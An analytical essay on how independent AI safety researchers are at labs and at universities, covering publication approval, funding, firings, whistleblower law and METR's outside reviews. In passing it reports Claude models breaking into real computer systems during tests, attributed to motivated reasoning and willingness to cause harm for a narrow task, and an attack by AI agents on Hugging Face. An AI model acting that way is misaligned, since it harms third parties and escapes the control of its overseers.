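In July 2023 OpenAI gave its superalignment team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had already secured. The team lasted about ten months. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* that he also said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

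The pledge was smaller than it may sound, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 and didn't include a share of what the company bought later. If OpenAI's computing power had grown tenfold, the pledged amount would have been 2 per cent of the new total.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is a critic's estimate, and OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record. Kokotajlo also said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. Closing the team therefore didn't end all of its research, but the researchers needed another team's permission to continue.

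Burns at Anthropic and Jenner at Google DeepMind both kept working on subjects from their PhDs. They may have chosen their own topics, or the companies may have already wanted that research done and hired them for it, but only the researchers and their managers would know which.

Doctoral students also depend on other people's priorities. A student on a research assistantship normally works on whatever the advisor's grant is for. Jenner and Treutlein had more freedom than most because they had personal fellowships, but these came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with a strong interest in existential risk from AI. A student who wanted to study something unrelated would have been less likely to get one.

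A student with a fellowship and a tolerant advisor can probably count on pursuing the same research question for longer than a lab employee can. The employee may get far more computing power, but management can reassign it at any time. Tenured professors have the most secure freedom, and someone who never finishes the PhD will almost certainly not become one.

### Money from the labs

Some of the money for academic safety research comes from the companies it studies. In December 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for research on superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic groups, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. The $75,000 stipend was well above what Berkeley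 or Stanford now pays a research assistant.

OpenAI was paying students to stay at university and work on questions it had chosen. That might help a student finish a PhD, but it makes the student less independent of OpenAI than a federal grant would.

The dependence can also be informal. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic helped with the paper Burns wrote at Berkeley, though nothing suggests this influenced its conclusions, which had little to do with Anthropic's products. It would be more worrying if a company provided resources for a study of whether its own model was safe.

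Concerns about industry's influence on researchers predate the current boom in safety research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, examined computer science faculty at four universities, including Berkeley and Stanford. More than half of those whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common such funding was, but not whether it changed anyone's results. A professor can take money from Google for work on computer vision and still criticise Google's safety record.

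Academics who take no money from AI labs may still need access to the labs' models. A student can study a model with public weights without permission, but testing Claude or ChatGPT through a paid interface means accepting the company's terms and risking the loss of the account. Research on unreleased models requires an invitation from the lab. This gives the labs some influence over which academic criticism is possible, even if they never ask to see a draft.

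University researchers are still more independent of a lab than its employees are. They can usually find another funder or switch to a different model without losing their jobs. A safety researcher at a lab depends on that one company for salary, computing power, access to models and permission to publish.

### Permission to publish

The most detailed first-hand account of paper approval at a lab is *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), in which Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack AI systems, explains why he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. He had joined Google Brain, which later became part of DeepMind, after finishing a PhD in 2018. He found it considerably harder to get papers approved than when he had joined, and had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say".

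Carlini blamed DeepMind's leadership and said his own managers had supported him in every way possible. He thinks that research on security flaws in machine learning should be open by default, and that scientific papers should be free of publicity and legalistic hedging. He didn't publish the details of his complaints, so outsiders can't tell which papers the company delayed or why.

Few junior researchers could leave a job over a disagreement about publishing research, as Carlini did. He had seven years at his former employer and a strong reputation, and he acknowledged that being able to leave a good job for this reason was a privilege. Before he joined Anthropic, he spent over twenty hours talking to its staff, from co-founders to junior researchers. He concluded that Anthropic shared his views on publishing security research, and it assured him that he could work on the safety problems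 he cared about. He said he didn't know whether anyone else would get the same assurances, and a student who leaves a PhD after two and a half years probably wouldn't.

Less than a month later, the Financial Times reported on DeepMind's publication rules. The report relied on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Researchers could not publish some papers at all, including those with sensitive information about Gemini models, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. These articles all draw on the same newspaper report, so they don't corroborate one another, but Carlini's separate account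 is consistent with it.

According to Joshua Berkowitz's blog, DeepMind replied that the process saves wasted effort by telling researchers early what they will be able to publish, and that the company still publishes hundreds of papers a year. The blog describes the embargo as applying to "strategic" papers on generative AI. The number of published papers doesn't show what the company held back.

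Safety papers may clear company review more easily than papers on how to build better models. Jenner published two papers within six months of joining Google DeepMind, so the company can't have held either for six months unless he had finished it before he arrived. The second paper is the closest comparison between someone with a doctorate and someone apparently without one, because Emmons and Jenner were its first two authors. There is no sign that the company treated them differently, but the paper was about monitoring AI systems in general, so it was unlikely to embarrass Google.

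A paper that criticises the company's products is a harder test of independence. In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left in a public dispute after the company objected to a paper on the risks of large language models. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. Gebru had a doctorate from Stanford, but that evidently wasn't enough to settle the dispute in her favour.

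Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. He told Goldman that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was "crucial", which neither confirms nor denies Kokotajlo's claim.

### When labs publish bad news

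The labs do publish results that reflect badly on their own models or methods. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Burns wrote at OpenAI, concluded that the company's standard way of training assistants would probably work poorly on superhuman models. But the finding may have been easier to publish because it also supported the case for funding the superalignment team.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. Staff found the fourth, which that search had missed, while preparing transcripts for METR, a non-profit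 evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to the configuration error and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had told the affected organisations, so the incidents might have become public anyway, but it didn't need to disclose the faults in the models.

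In another example, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that it had gone 11 months without bioweapon filters on exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February report.

These disclosures are good evidence that Anthropic will publish embarrassing information. They are weaker evidence that an individual researcher there can do so, because the company decided what to release and when. What gets published could also still be biased. Suppose a lab's researchers produce 100 results that reflect well on its models and 100 that reflect badly, and the company releases all of the good ones but only 60 of the bad ones. Outsiders would see 60 bad results out of 160, or 37.5 per cent instead of half, so the models would look safer than they were even though many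 bad results had been published.

Universities don't usually review papers to protect a product. Stanford's policy on openness rules out secret research, though it lets a sponsor briefly delay a paper to check it for confidential information. An advisor can still discourage a student from publishing something, and a student who works with an AI lab may need that lab's approval. But if the advisor and co-authors agree, a student with an unflattering result about Gemini can post it the same day.

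### Criticising the employer

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed, and people who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox published the terms, OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so. It released former employees from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

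Burns left OpenAI around that time or in the following three months, so he may never have faced the old terms. Anyone who joined before May 2024 did not know that leaving might mean either staying silent or losing a large part of their pay, so a student comparing a PhD with a job offer could not have taken this into account.

Even without those terms, current employees were not free to share whatever they liked. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Kelvin Chan (2026) reports both sides' accounts in the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI alleged a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

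The researchers disputed this. Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems, and the researchers say in their letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

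Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make a system safer. Outsiders would need to see the policy and the messages to judge between them. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could lead staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong to decide it is safest to tell METR as little as possible. The researchers said they feared this kind of effect.

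California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, offers some protection, but probably not for disclosures to METR. It covers frontier developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act on it.

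The law would therefore protect a safety researcher who reported such a danger to the attorney general, but not one who took the same concern only to a journalist or an outside evaluator. It also doesn't cover ordinary disagreement, such as an opinion that the company spends too little on interpretability. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These rules apply to employees with or without a doctorate.

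People have criticised Anthropic openly, in one case while still working there. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, not on a safety team. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that the pressure to race could lead it to do so.

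The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was Treutlein's mentor at MATS, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Few companies would welcome such a statement from a senior employee shortly before a stock market listing. Hubinger is hard to replace, though, and a new researcher might be less confident of saying the same thing without being punished.

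Doctoral students can criticise OpenAI without its permission, though they may hesitate if they hope to work there or if their advisor receives money from a lab. They have more reason to be careful about criticising their advisor, because they need the advisor's support to stay in the programme and state laws on frontier AI don't protect them if they lose it.

### Checks from outside

Outsiders don't have to rely entirely on what a lab's employees say if somebody independent can inspect the evidence. METR is the main organisation doing this, and its access has improved over the past year.

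In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

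Anthropic had the right to redact the review or to stop METR from publishing it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not change their conclusions. When a company lets an unfavourable review appear that it could have blocked, that is good evidence that it tolerates criticism. A favourable review would be less convincing, because readers couldn't know whether the company had blocked others.

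METR got better terms for its next assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic shared extensive private data as well as the risk report. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether the missing material mattered to its findings. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

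Outside review can also lead a company to change what it publishes. In May, METR (2026) released an original and an updated review of Anthropic's February report, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the update anticipated. Google, Meta and OpenAI have also accepted some scrutiny, joining Anthropic in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

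Some people doubt that METR is independent enough for this role. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

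The criticism about authority is stronger. METR has been willing to publish unfavourable findings about Anthropic, which suggests that the social ties haven't silenced it, but it still needs the company's permission to see the evidence, whereas a government regulator could demand it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, but this access is voluntary and the company can withdraw it.

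METR also recruits from the labs it evaluates. Joe Benton, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left for METR in 2026. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition drives every frontier company to spend too little on safety, and that the public can't push for restraint while it can't see the most advanced work. Hubinger had been his manager. Because Benton worked at Anthropic, he knows what to ask it for, but he may also be reviewing the work of friends.

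### Leaving the lab

Engels went to METR at the same time as Benton. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reports that the two plan to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from human instructions or intentions. Engels has left both a PhD and a frontier lab, and then criticised the industry in public. He is the clearest example of how someone without a doctorate can leave the company that hired them.

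Burns has moved even more often. He worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and then in 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models, although he is not known to have completed a doctorate. But while he was still onboarding, the department gave the job to Chris Fall, who had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in the first Trump administration.

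An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Fall has a doctorate and has run a government office, and either could have counted in his favour. Burns's last employer may also have counted against him. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, had declared the company a "supply chain risk". None of these explanations has been confirmed. If Anthropic was the reason, the career Burns left Berkeley to pursue had made him less acceptable as a regulator, regardless of his degree.

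Researchers without a doctorate have fewer options when they leave a lab. When Carlini left Google DeepMind, he considered joining Anthropic, starting a non-profit and applying for a faculty post. Someone without a PhD could realistically choose only between the first two. They might be able to return and finish the degree, but only for a limited time. If Jenner withdrew when he joined Google DeepMind, he would have to submit a new application to return to Berkeley after early 2030.

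Equity can make leaving harder or easier, depending on whether it has vested (become the employee's to keep). Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain if Anthropic's valuation rose. But he still held equity in OpenAI, which would make it easier for him to give up his Anthropic equity.

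An employee who left Anthropic around the time of its listing could have given up $1 million or more in unvested options. Once vested, that $1 million could pay for several years of independent research. A student who left the PhD early and joined in 2024 would have more vested equity by now than a classmate who finished and joined in 2026, and could better afford to quit. But anyone who keeps their shares after leaving the company still benefits when it does well, which is a conflict of interest if they go on to evaluate or regulate it.

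If an unfinished degree makes someone more dependent on a lab, the most likely reason is their visa. International students who graduate in computer science can usually work in the United States for up to three years under their student status, without an employer petitioning for a work visa. Students who leave before finishing the PhD may lose that option and need a lab to sponsor a visa sooner, unless they have completed all the coursework or taken a master's on the way.

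People on the main employer-sponsored visas generally have up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change their status or leave the country. Someone planning to resign can arrange the next job first, but someone fired for talking to an evaluator can't. A researcher on one of these visas therefore has a good reason to avoid a dispute that a citizen might risk. No known early leaver has described a visa as a reason for staying at a lab or keeping quiet, but that is also what one would expect if visa worries kept people from speaking.
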